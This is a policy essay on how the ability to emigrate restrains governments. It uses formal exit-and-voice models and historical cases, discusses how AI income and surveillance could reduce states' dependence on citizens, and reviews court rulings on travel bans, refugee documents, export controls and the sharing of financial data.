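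Adam Smith thought capital was harder to tax than land because its owner could hide it and move it. He argued that the state would need an inquisition that "no people could support" to find out what everyone owned. Money is still easy to move, but governments now automatically exchange information about financial accounts, which has removed much of the secrecy that Smith's argument relied on.

Hirschman was less enthusiastic about capital flight than Montesquieu had been. Rich people move their money when a ruler behaves arbitrarily, but also when an elected government tries to tax their privileges or share the gains from growth more fairly. The threat to move money can then block reform. He expected this to matter most in smaller and poorer countries. In the largest economies, owners of capital have nowhere better to go, so they try to influence public opinion instead, much as California's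 billionaires did in 2026. *The politics of capital flight*, an article on Latin America, also treats the power to move wealth abroad as an old restraint on the state, and adds that new technology has greatly increased it.

Hirschman also described societies in which leaving was so easy that it largely replaced politics. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who thought their chief was too demanding, or bad at finding food, joined another band. Few people had reason to argue for better leadership, and no larger state developed. If leaving is always the easier response, voice may never become strong.

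### A model of exit and voice

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach modeled this relationship between exit and voice as a game in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006). Citizens and their leaders disagree about a policy. The citizens get x from it, a number between 0 and 1, and the leaders get the rest, 1 − x. If the citizens leave the country, they get qC and the leaders get qL. These two amounts add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain if the citizens stay.

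Before the leaders choose a policy, the citizens can organise, which lowers their payoff by w. If they don't, the leaders make one offer, which the citizens can accept or refuse. The citizens will accept any offer at least as good as leaving, so the leaders offer exactly qC.

Organised citizens can bargain. The two sides split evenly what they save by avoiding departure, which is 1 − qC − qL. The citizens therefore get

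x = qC + (1 − qC − qL)/2 = (1 + qC − qL)/2

They still have to pay w, so organising is worthwhile only if

w < (1 − qC − qL)/2

Some invented numbers show how the pieces interact.

| Situation | qC | qL | w | Citizens organise if w is below | Citizens get, after costs | Leaders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 (yes) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Surveillance makes organising harder | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 (no) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
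| Automation makes departures less costly to leaders | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 (no) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Leaving becomes more attractive | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.175 (no) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Leaving and organising are both hard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 (no) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Surveillance silences citizens by making it too hard to organise, while automation silences them by reducing what they could win. Gehlbach gives an example of people staying quiet because they had little to win. In Russia in the 1990s, many workers put up with months of unpaid wages. The employers who paid late often dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

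A better chance of leaving also stops the citizens from organising, but it makes them better off because the leaders have to offer 0.45 to keep them, which is more than the citizens had gained by bargaining. Hirschman feared that exit would weaken voice, while other writers noted that governments listen most to people who can move. Both can be right, because people can have influence without organising.

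A government that has made protest hopeless still has to offer people as much as they could get by leaving, and what they get then depends only on that alternative. If AI surveillance makes protest harder to organise, the ability to leave therefore becomes more important to the people who stay.

Leaders can lose by making it harder to leave, although they always gain from making it harder to organise. Suppose that qC is 0.45, as in the fourth row, and new exit controls cut it to 0.35. The citizens now have reason to organise, because the threshold has risen to 0.225, above w, which is 0.2. The leaders' payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.425. To restore it through exit controls alone, they would have to cut qC to 0.1. This may be why some dictators open the border while they arrest protesters at home.

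Loyalty can help or hurt citizens. A person who loves her country too much to leave it has a lower qC, so her government can treat her worse. But if loyalty makes people more willing to organise, it lowers w. At the starting point, halving w would give citizens 0.45 instead of 0.35.

In this heavily simplified model, all citizens are alike and everyone knows what everyone else would gain by leaving, so the leaders always offer enough to keep them and nobody leaves. The model also assumes that citizens manage to organise whenever they would benefit, although in reality many people would rather let their neighbours take the risk.

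The model's most important omission for AI is probably the difference in people's prospects abroad. If an engineer's qC is 0.45 and a low-wage worker's is 0.1, a government that must treat them alike has to offer both 0.45 to keep the engineer. A government that can identify people with good prospects could offer the engineer a tax break and leave the worker with 0.1, so the engineer's ability to leave would no longer protect the worker.

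### When a government doesn't mind people leaving

Gehlbach assumes that what citizens get if they leave (qC) and what leaders get if citizens leave (qL) add up to less than 1, the total the two sides share if citizens stay. Automation could break this assumption. If machines do most of the work, leaders might get 0.8 even after the citizens leave. Citizens with a qC of 0.3 will stay only if the leaders offer them at least 0.3. That would leave the leaders with at most 0.7, so they would rather let the citizens go. These citizens can still leave, but threatening to do so no longer gets them better treatment at home.

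People with a qC of 0.1 would stay in the same country. The leaders can retain them by offering 0.1 and keep 0.9 for themselves. In this example, the people with the best prospects abroad leave, and the rest stay on poor terms.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) focuses more directly on whether a government needs its citizens. In the paper's game, the government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can accept the loss and get 0, leave and get E, or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. The government gets L if she remains loyal, perhaps because she keeps investing or paying taxes.

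If the citizen protests, the government can return what it took or ignore her. It gives in only if she would rather leave than accept the loss (E is above 0) and the government values her loyalty more than what it took (L is above 1).

Suppose E is 0.4, c is 0.3 and L is 1.5. A successful protest is worth 0.7 to her, so she protests. The government gives in because keeping her is worth 1.5 and ignoring her would leave it with 1. If AI cuts L to 0.8, the government would ignore her, so she leaves without protesting. If L stays at 1.5 but she has nowhere to go, the government also ignores her, because it can keep both her loyalty and what it took.

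In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything from a citizen. It takes nothing if it needs her and knows she could leave. This makes power hard to observe, because the most powerful people never have to complain. Clark and colleagues suggest that in 2008 the American government rescued banks more quickly than car makers partly because finance could move more easily. Silence can also be a sign of weakness, since people who can't leave may say nothing even when the government depends heavily on them.

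The two models differ on what people with no way out can achieve. Gehlbach's citizens can still organise and win something if w is low enough, but in the game that Clark and his co-authors describe, protest without an exit threat always fails. Clark and his co-authors count any withdrawal of support as exit, including working less or moving savings, so a general strike is a kind of exit even if nobody crosses a border. Their result is therefore compatible with cases in which people with nowhere to go have brought down governments.

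### If AI pays the taxes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and obey most laws without constant force. To get educated workers and willing soldiers, rulers built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI does much of the work, the policing and the administration, rulers will have less reason to keep ordinary people content. In Gehlbach's terms, qL would rise, and in the other model, L would fall.

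Taxes are the easiest part of this argument to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Workers in the United States have long received about 60 per cent of national income, so α is about 0.4 there. If ε is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, taxes on work can raise at most 37.5 per cent of national income. The maximum falls to 23 per cent if α rises to 0.7, and to 9 per cent if α reaches 0.9, at which point a thousand engineers moving abroad would barely affect tax revenue.

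In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) adds that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. A strike is no longer much of a threat if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Carvalho presents the collapse of democratic institutions as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

He also points out that governments outside the United States may struggle to tax AI profits. An AI company can place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries for using it, so that little profit appears where its customers live. A government could then lose income tax from workers without gaining much from AI. It might depend more on its remaining taxpayers, and so have more reason either to treat them well or to stop them from leaving.

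Irwin and colleagues propose to tax AI where people use it, with a surcharge on the text or other output that a model processes. At a rate of 10 per cent, the government would collect $10 on a customer's $100 bill. Only final customers would pay the tax, so the government would still need residents who could afford AI services, but it would not necessarily need them as workers.

### The comparison with oil states

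Oil-funded governments, which researchers call rentier states, already get much of their income without taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the ruler can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

Irwin and colleagues go further and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This describes Saudi Arabia and Oman poorly, since their governments provide citizens with free schooling and health care and employ many of them. But these citizens have little power to remove their rulers, and oil money lets a government treat people well or badly without asking them.

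Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a government's income alone doesn't determine how it behaves. The order may matter, because citizens who already have elections and courts can decide what happens to the new money, while citizens of a dictatorship have to hope that their ruler will share it.

AI income also differs from oil income because an oil field can't be moved. A company that sells AI services may be able to move its profits abroad, and some firms can move much of their work too. A government that depended on AI taxes might therefore still worry about exit, but mainly by companies. It could respond by cutting their taxes while continuing to neglect its citizens.

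### What governments would still need

This argument is mostly about the future. Most governments still depend largely on taxes that ordinary people pay, and they may continue to need people for other reasons even if AI replaces much of the work people do.

Russia still needs soldiers, despite its heavy use of drones. *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, a newsletter essay, notes that rulers who wanted citizens to fight for them once had to promise a closer relationship with the people, which helped democracy spread. But it also notes that Russia has recruited prisoners and members of ethnic minorities instead of relying on ordinary citizens. Russia has also introduced automatic travel bans. A government that needs soldiers can close the border instead of granting rights.

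Governments face a similar choice over scarce talent, and China has responded by restricting the travel of its leading AI specialists. In the Clark model, a government leaves citizens alone only if it needs them and they can emigrate, so being needed doesn't protect people who can't.

Some governments also depend on people choosing to live under them. The newsletter essay argues that Dubai and Singapore justify their authority partly on the grounds that residents chose to live there and could have gone elsewhere. Dubai would look less successful if its foreign accountants and builders left, so its rulers have a reason to keep it attractive, especially to people with other good options. A builder whose alternative is poverty in Pakistan has much less influence than an accountant who could move to Zurich.

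Investors who can move their capital abroad would probably keep more bargaining power than workers. They may demand secure property, reliable courts and low taxes. Independent courts would also benefit journalists, but investors could settle for courts that enforce contracts and don't protect political prisoners.

### If AI weakens the state

AI could also make governments weaker. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives only in a narrow corridor between a state so strong that it crushes society and one too weak to keep order or protect rights. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on this idea in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, and think that very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

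Bullock and his co-authors describe an arms race over what the state can see. Officials could use AI to follow payments and movements in real time, while citizens could use it to create complicated financial structures or false identities. Billions of AI agents could also produce more activity than anyone can follow. Even if a government does see more, it may not act on what it learns. They cite a test of a system for detecting tax fraud, in which inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear process for doing so.

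The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that slow governments will break up or shrink to a few basic tasks unless they adapt. People may find it easier to leave such a state because officials can't keep track of them or guard the whole border. But the state's failure to keep order may be why they want to leave, and foreign consulates may not trust its documents. A weak government can't easily repress the people who stay, but it also can't do much in response to their demands.

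A strong state with its own AI income can ignore the threat to leave, but a weak state that can't collect taxes from AI companies may take it more seriously, if it has enough control over its own officials to offer people anything better.

### Ireland and East Germany

Some historical cases test whether emigration restrains governments, although none involves AI. In the late 1950s, Ireland lost about 15 of every 1,000 residents each year, mostly to Britain. Hirschman relates that the Irish had once called emigration a safety valve but by then compared it to a haemophiliac's bleeding. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the government adopted a plan to attract foreign investment and create jobs. No party opposed it.

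Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. The plan may have helped, but Britain's economy was also weaker and offered fewer jobs. The case is better evidence that emigration changed government policy than that the new policy worked.

East Germany was losing people at the same time and responded by building the Berlin Wall. Its leaders needed the people who were leaving just as much as Ireland's did. But Irish politicians could not realistically have stopped people from leaving, because they faced elections and few voters would have accepted being kept from jobs in Britain. The threat to leave seems to restrain governments best where citizens already have enough say in government to keep the border open.

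### East Germany in 1989

For decades, emigration seems to have weakened opposition within East Germany, because some people could still leave and the regime let some of its loudest critics go. East Germany had nothing comparable to Poland's strong Catholic Church, which could shelter an opposition movement.

In 1989 both exit and voice increased. Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May, and tens of thousands of East Germans eventually left that way. Crowds then filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, many of them chanting that they were staying. By December, the Wall was open and the government was negotiating with the opposition.

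In a 1993 essay, Hirschman asked why exit (leaving) and voice (protest) had suddenly begun to reinforce each other in East Germany. Clark and colleagues answer that protests began to work because East Germans could now credibly threaten to leave. The government's concessions showed that it had needed its citizens all along.

The answer is less obvious in Gehlbach's model, where a better chance of leaving makes people less likely to organise. He suggests that w fell because the Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary, which made protest look less dangerous. He also suggests that qL fell because East Germany's new leaders were more worried about the exodus than the old ones had been. Both changes would encourage people to organise, even though leaving had become easier.

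Information is probably part of the explanation too. When a family left through Hungary, its neighbours saw that the government could no longer stop people from leaving. Many had kept their unhappiness to themselves, and the departure showed them that others shared it. Someone who had thought she would be protesting alone could now expect others to join her.

This fits what the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found when they compared East German counties and towns. Gehlbach reports their finding that places with more emigration had more protest, except where emigration was very high, and there protest was lower. The first departures may have encouraged people to speak out, while very large losses took away the friends and colleagues they would have protested with.

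### Sweden after the frosts

About a quarter of Sweden's population emigrated in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly to the United States. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), the economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied how this affected the places emigrants left. They could not measure the effect just by comparing places with more and less emigration, because poverty might have caused both emigration and political unrest.

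Karadja and Prawitz used the severe frosts of the 1860s, which ruined harvests and started an early wave of emigration. A frost led to more departures where people could reach a port cheaply. Relatives then followed the first emigrants for decades, so early differences in emigration between otherwise similar places became much larger. Because the places were otherwise similar, it is more likely that emigration caused the political differences Karadja and Prawitz found later.

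Places in Sweden with more emigration had more members in labour organisations, more people on strike and higher election turnout. Their local governments also spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt representative institutions. Emigration strengthened the political voice of those who stayed and seems to have led to better treatment for them.

Gehlbach's condition alone would predict less organising as America became more attractive. But the chance to emigrate may also have made organising less risky, since a farm worker who lost his job for joining a union could go to his brother in Minnesota. Suppose that qC rises from 0.3 to 0.4 as America becomes more attractive, w falls from 0.3 to 0.15 as organising becomes less risky, and qL stays at 0.2. The workers used to stay silent and get 0.3. They now organise, because w is below the new threshold of 0.2, and get 0.45 after subtracting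 w. Employers also needed the workers who remained, which made strikes more effective.

### Germany after 1848

Emigration seems to have had the opposite effect in Germany. In 1848 revolutionaries demanded elected parliaments and civil rights, and the German states defeated them. More than a million Germans moved to the United States over the next five years, according to *Exit and Voice*, a study of the emigration's long-term consequences. Places that lost more people between 1848 and 1854 later gave more votes to the Nazi Party. Where emigration was one standard deviation higher, the Nazi share of the vote was 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. If one standard deviation of the vote share were ten percentage points, the difference would be one to three points.

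The places that lost many revolutionaries may have differed in other ways that mattered eighty years later. However, the study finds no such effect from earlier and later waves of emigration, when people left mainly for economic reasons. If the effect only reflected that some places were poor or easy to leave, those waves should show a similar pattern. The loss of both political leaders and ordinary citizens mattered. The effect probably lasted partly because local newspapers and social clubs changed. For example, a town whose liberal newspaper editor emigrated may have gone without a liberal newspaper for many years.

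Italy's experience looks similar over a shorter period. Hirschman cites research finding that, in the decade before the First World War, areas with more emigration had fewer socialist votes. This is only a correlation, but it fits his view that many people who left for America might have become radicals at home. More hopefully, he suggests that European governments may have felt safer about giving more people the vote once many of the angriest had gone.

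### Why departures had different effects

The difference between Sweden and Germany probably has a lot to do with who left. Most Swedish emigrants were looking for land or better wages. Many of the people who would run a union or a temperance society stayed, and had relatives abroad who could help if things went wrong. In Germany, the emigrants after 1848 included a large share of the people who had organised the revolution or read its newspapers, so those who stayed had lost many of their leaders.

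The number and speed of departures mattered as well. In 1989, a moderate number of departures seems to have encouraged protest, but the largest losses weakened it. For departures to encourage protest, people also have to learn from them that their government is weak or that their neighbours are unhappy. After East Germany's 1983 reform, those who stayed mostly learned that applying to leave could work.

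AI could change both who leaves and what others learn from their departure. A government that used AI to find likely organisers and quickly issued them passports would make emigration more like Germany's after 1848. If it censored news of their departure, fewer people would learn that others were discontented too. Face recognition would also make joining a protest riskier, as it seems to have done in China. But an exile can use AI to translate and publish her account of why she left, and people at home may see it before the censors do.

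## Laws and designs that protect the ability to leave

Courts and foreign governments can make some steps of leaving easier, even for people whose own rulers no longer need them. An exit ban, for instance, does less harm to a traveller who knows about it before she buys a ticket and can ask a judge to review it. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to give reasons for restricting someone's departure and to handle proceedings quickly.

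### Notice, reasons and appeal

Pakistan's courts have repeatedly tested these safeguards. The country has a statutory Exit Control List and a Passport Control List, but its border authorities also ran a "blacklist" and a provisional list that no statute mentioned. In February 2026 the Peshawar High Court declared the blacklist and the provisional list illegal, according to Dawn's *PHC stops govt from imposing travel curbs without prior notice to citizens* (2026). It ruled that officials must notify people before banning them from travel, and then issue an order that gives reasons. In urgent national security cases, they may give notice up to 24 hours after the ban starts. The interior ministry must also defend its specific reasons for listing each person, and can't rely on "agency reports or security flags".

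A government that used AI to choose whom to ban from leaving would find that last requirement hard to meet. Someone accused of owing wages to his workers can dispute the claim, but a score that rates him likely to emigrate gives him almost nothing to dispute.

The Islamabad High Court ruled on Pakistan's Passport Control List twice in June 2026. It first held that deportation from another country for overstaying a visa does not by itself justify a travel ban, The News reports in *Placement on PCL for overstaying abroad illegal* (2026). Later that month it ordered officials to remove Zain Atiq, whom Turkey had deported in 2022, from the list. Federal investigators had recommended removing him, but the passport office refused, Mahmood writes in *IHC rules travel bans require due process* (2026). The court found no record that any competent authority had ever decided to keep him on the list.

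In September the same court struck down the rule that let agencies add people to the list by recommendation. Officers had stopped the petitioner, Moin Ud Din, on his way to Saudi Arabia in December 2025 without giving a reason, according to Mahmood's *IHC strikes down PCL placement provision* (2026). He had served a prison sentence in Britain for killing someone while driving drunk, and the government argued that he had damaged Pakistan's reputation. He won after about nine months and several visits to court.

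Winning a case doesn't always get a name off the list. *IHC orders PCL names removed by Monday* (Mahmood, 2026) describes a hearing about three people who were still on the list despite court orders. Their lawyer said an interior ministry committee was deciding on removals, and the judge asked what law allowed a committee to review his court's orders. The judge said more than 100 contempt petitions were pending in the court, though they may not all have concerned travel. *Citizen’s Name Removed from PCL on Court Order, Contempt Petition Disposed of* (Mahmood, 2026) describes another man's case, in which the court set a deadline after he filed a contempt petition and officials removed his name in time, in October.

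Higher courts can also undo a legal victory. In April the Federal Constitutional Court suspended a Lahore ruling against long travel bans, so the government can impose them again until the court decides the appeal, according to Dawn's *FCC restores govt’s power to render passports inactive* (2026).

Courts can also overturn broader travel bans. The Indian state of Haryana barred its employees from travelling abroad for several months in 2026 as an austerity measure. A nurse who wanted to sit a professional exam in Australia challenged the ban, and a court struck it down as "grossly disproportionate", according to The Pioneer's *HC quashes blanket ban on foreign travel by Govt employees in Haryana* (2026).

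All these petitioners had courts willing to rule against the government. In Algeria, security agencies impose travel bans with no clear way to appeal, according to *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026). Slipowitz and colleagues describe the Saudi activist Loujain al-Hathloul, who still could not leave after her official travel ban ended.

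Courts also struggle with large numbers of appeals. If a tenth of the 499,000 people whom the imaginary classifier wrongly flagged went to court, judges would have about 50,000 cases. Bans that expire unless an official gives reasons for renewing them would help people who can't afford a lawyer. The Peshawar court did something similar when it ordered that its petitioners' names would come off the Exit Control List if the government didn't decide their pending reviews within 15 days. Programmers could add expiry dates to an automatic register as easily as the bans themselves.

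### Papers from another government

An exile whose government refuses her a passport can sometimes get a substitute from the country where she lives. The 1951 Refugee Convention requires states to issue travel documents to refugees lawfully staying in their territory. Serbia had a law providing for these documents, but its interior ministers did not write the regulations needed to apply it, and a Syrian refugee waited seven years for one. The European Court of Human Rights, in *S.E. v. Serbia* (2023), found that this had impaired the "very essence" of his right to leave. Serbia issued its first such documents in March 2024, less than nine months after the judgment, according to the Council of Europe's *Serbia* (2024).

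Many exiles don't have refugee status, so the convention doesn't cover them. Of the 139,343 Belarusians with residence documents in Poland in April 2026, only 1,028 were recognised refugees. Poland offers Belarusians a travel document under a simplified procedure. It has extended the procedure to the end of 2026, according to Belsat's *Poland extends simplified travel document issuance for Belarusians again*. Poland has issued 11,016 of these documents since 2020, including 1,483 in the first quarter of 2026, as Nasha Niva reports in *Over 139 Thousand Belarusians Have Residence Documents in Poland* (2026).

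At that rate, Poland would issue about 5,900 a year. If a tenth of Belarusian passports expire each year, as assumed earlier, that includes about 14,000 held by these residents. Some can safely go home to renew theirs, but the gap suggests that others may be going without a valid travel document.

Other countries differ in whether they accept an exile's expired passport. Spain accepts expired Belarusian passports for some official procedures, according to Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya's Office, which represents the exiled opposition. Reform.news reports in *Belarusians With Expired Passports Face Legalisation Problems in Ukraine* that Ukraine has told foreigners with temporary residence permits to renew or confirm them, which requires a valid passport. Slipowitz and colleagues recommend documents that last long enough to spare people constant renewals. In Lithuania, though, one Belarusian got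 her daughter a foreigner's passport valid for only a year.

Like the Nansen passport, these documents cannot be cancelled by the home government. They matter for the political prisoners whom Belarus released and expelled in 2025 and 2026, because Belarus then invalidated their passports, according to the EUAA. But a host country's document does not help a journalist who is still in Minsk waiting for a passport.

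### Limits on selling surveillance technology

Countries that make surveillance equipment can refuse to sell it to repressive governments. The EU tightened its export rules for this purpose in 2021. In 2024, its member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products, including 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Council of the EU reports that member states refused 487 exports that year, but this figure covers all goods with both civilian and military uses and doesn't show how many were surveillance products.

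Human Rights Watch (2026) concludes that EU export rules have failed to keep surveillance technology from governments known to spy on critics. Its examples include exports from Bulgaria and Poland to countries such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. The European Commission publishes little detail about these exports. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission told Human Rights Watch that combined figures could reveal commercial secrets because so few companies export these products.

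A buyer may also find another supplier. The Canadian company Sandvine provided technology for Pakistan's national internet firewall until it pulled out in 2023. The Chinese company Geedge Networks then supplied a new version, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). But the new firewall also used components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. Western governments might therefore have hindered the replacement by controlling exports of parts as well as finished systems, at least until Chinese firms could make the parts themselves.

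China is the main exporter of surveillance AI. Martin Beraja, whose research linked police AI to fewer protests, says symbolic controls don't work on governments that trade little with the countries imposing them (Olvera, 2024, *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*). Export limits can keep a company from taking part in abuses, and they may raise the price of the equipment or delay its delivery. They do little to restrict language models that anyone can download, and they can't prevent a travel ban that needs only a list of passport numbers.

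### Misuse of police notices

Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political matters, and people can ask an independent commission to delete a notice against them. Under a 2015 policy, Interpol generally removes a notice against a recognised refugee if the country she fled requested the notice. But the target has to know about the notice to complain, and she may learn of it only when a border guard detains her. Copies can also remain in national police databases after Interpol deletes the original.

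The country that receives a notice can do more, because it decides whether to arrest anyone. The United States doesn't treat a wanted-person notice alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. Slipowitz and colleagues recommend extra checks on requests from governments known to pursue their critics abroad. A country could compare each notice with its own asylum records before sending it to border posts, which would protect recognised refugees without shielding people wanted for ordinary crimes such as murder. An exile on a short visit would have no asylum record there, so officers would still need to check who sent the request.

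### Secrecy for the family and for the thief

A government has to know what a family owns in order to seize it. Jews who left Germany in 1939 lost nearly everything they had declared, so a foreign account that officials didn't know about could pay for a new start. People can't always tell in advance that they will need such protection. If a shopkeeper reports his foreign savings to an elected government, a dictator may have that record ten years later.

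But the same secrecy can hurt the families it is supposed to protect. After the Second World War, Swiss banks turned away heirs of murdered customers for lacking death certificates or account papers. The country's two largest banks agreed in 1998 to pay $1.25 billion to settle claims over their wartime conduct.

Secrecy also helps officials steal from the people who most need to leave. The economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers studied 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid. When aid arrived, bank deposits from those countries rose in tax havens by an average of about 7.5 per cent of the aid, but did not rise elsewhere. The data don't show who owned the accounts, but the timing and the choice of havens suggest that members of the elite were taking a share. Such theft may give people another reason to emigrate, for example if it prevents a clinic from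 opening.

The effect of sharing account data depends on who receives it. If the president is the thief, sending his bank balance to his own country's tax office will probably achieve nothing, and the same transfer may expose a dissident's savings. Foreign prosecutors are more likely to catch him, and they need to know who really owns the companies that hold his money. If the thief is a businessman or mid-level official, though, the home tax office may be the only authority interested in the case.

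A threshold would exempt small savers. The accounts reported in 2023 held about €90,000 on average, but large fortunes raise that average. Suppose 90 of every 100 accounts hold €20,000 each and the other ten hold €720,000 each. A €50,000 threshold would then exempt 90 per cent of account holders, and reporting would still cover 80 per cent of the money. An official could avoid the rule by splitting €720,000 among 15 banks, unless the country holding the accounts added them up. A threshold would help the engineer but not the business owner, whose savings his government may be after.

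Recognised refugees need a narrower fix, because even after they move, a bank may treat an old address or a second tax residence as a reason to report their account data to the country they fled. The host state could order its banks to stop such reports when a customer shows proof of refugee status. The host state would still receive the data, so the customer couldn't use the exemption to avoid its taxes. Refugee law already excludes people when there is serious reason to think they have committed grave non-political crimes, which should keep out many fleeing embezzlers. The exemption would not help anyone who has not yet escaped.

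Countries can also refuse to send data to a government likely to misuse it. The existing agreements limit the data to tax purposes, and they let each country choose its partners and suspend exchange with any partner that seriously breaks the confidentiality rules. The underlying tax convention also lets a state withhold information if sending it would violate its own public policy. Swiss law lets an account holder object if the transfer would cause her unreasonable harm because the receiving state lacks rule-of-law guarantees.

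Governments have used some of these powers. In 2019 Switzerland received data from Bulgaria, Romania, Cyprus and five other places but sent them none, because the eight did not meet confidentiality and data security standards. Hackers had stolen the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency that summer. Some partners stopped sending data to Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. There seems to be no public case of a country doing this mainly because another persecutes its own citizens, and no count of people who have used the Swiss objection successfully.

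Refusing to share any data with a country would also protect its tax evaders. The sending country might do better to keep collecting the data but release a person's records only after a court has seen evidence of a specific crime. This would be slower than automatic exchange, and a dictator could invent evidence, but he would have to do so for each person separately and present it to a foreign judge.

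### Whether easier exit is fair

Many people object that making it easier to leave mainly benefits those who already have the most. A surgeon trained at public expense can take her skills abroad, and a business owner can take his fortune. The people who stay pay more tax for worse hospitals, and may lose the neighbours who would have complained most effectively.

Defenders of exit reply that a state that can't trap people has to treat them better, and that nobody owes lifelong service to a government that abuses them. History supports both sides, since emigration seems to have helped the people who stayed in Sweden but not those who stayed in Germany after 1848. The reply is more convincing when a government has to keep people by offering something everyone can use, such as honest courts, than when it can keep a surgeon with a private tax break.

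When skilled workers emigrate, their country doesn't always end up with fewer of them. The economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides studied the Philippines after the United States expanded visas for foreign nurses. So many Filipinos trained in the hope of going that the country licensed about nine additional nurses for each one who left. But the Philippines had private colleges that could expand quickly. A poor country with one small medical school can't replace its surgeons that way.

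Even where the objection is right, it is a better reason to bill some emigrants than to stop them from leaving. A legitimate government can claim unpaid taxes or the cost of a scholarship under a general rule that courts can review. It can collect the money in instalments after the person has moved, without keeping her passport. An exit ban is a poor substitute because, unlike a nurse, a billionaire can hire lawyers to fight it or move his money abroad while staying in the country.

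### What a repressive government can block

| Measure | Step it helps | Who can adopt it | How the home government can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and appeal for exit bans | Crossing the border | The home state | By ignoring its courts or imposing bans informally |
| Substitute travel documents | Staying and travelling abroad | The host country, if others accept the document | By withholding birth certificates and other records |
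| Limits on surveillance exports | Preparing to leave unnoticed | Countries that make the technology | By buying elsewhere or building its own |
| Checks on police notices | Staying safe abroad | Any country that receives them | By asking a friendly government directly |
| Limits on sending account data | Keeping savings | The country that holds the account | By forcing residents to declare foreign accounts |

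Most measures that other countries can adopt alone help people who have already left. Admission is the main exception, but destination countries have made it harder to get by fining airlines that carry people without visas. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to report such fines where they affect the right to leave another country. A government could cancel the fine if a passenger turns out to need asylum, but check-in staff can't judge who does, so cautious airlines would probably still refuse to board people without visas.

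A humanitarian visa avoids this problem because an embassy decides before she travels. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that EU law doesn't oblige member states to issue such visas to people who want to claim asylum on arrival, but they may do so under their own laws. Such visas affect the step in the four-step example where a modest improvement helped as much as making every other step certain. The home government has no say in whether a foreign embassy grants a visa, but it can still stop the holder at the airport.
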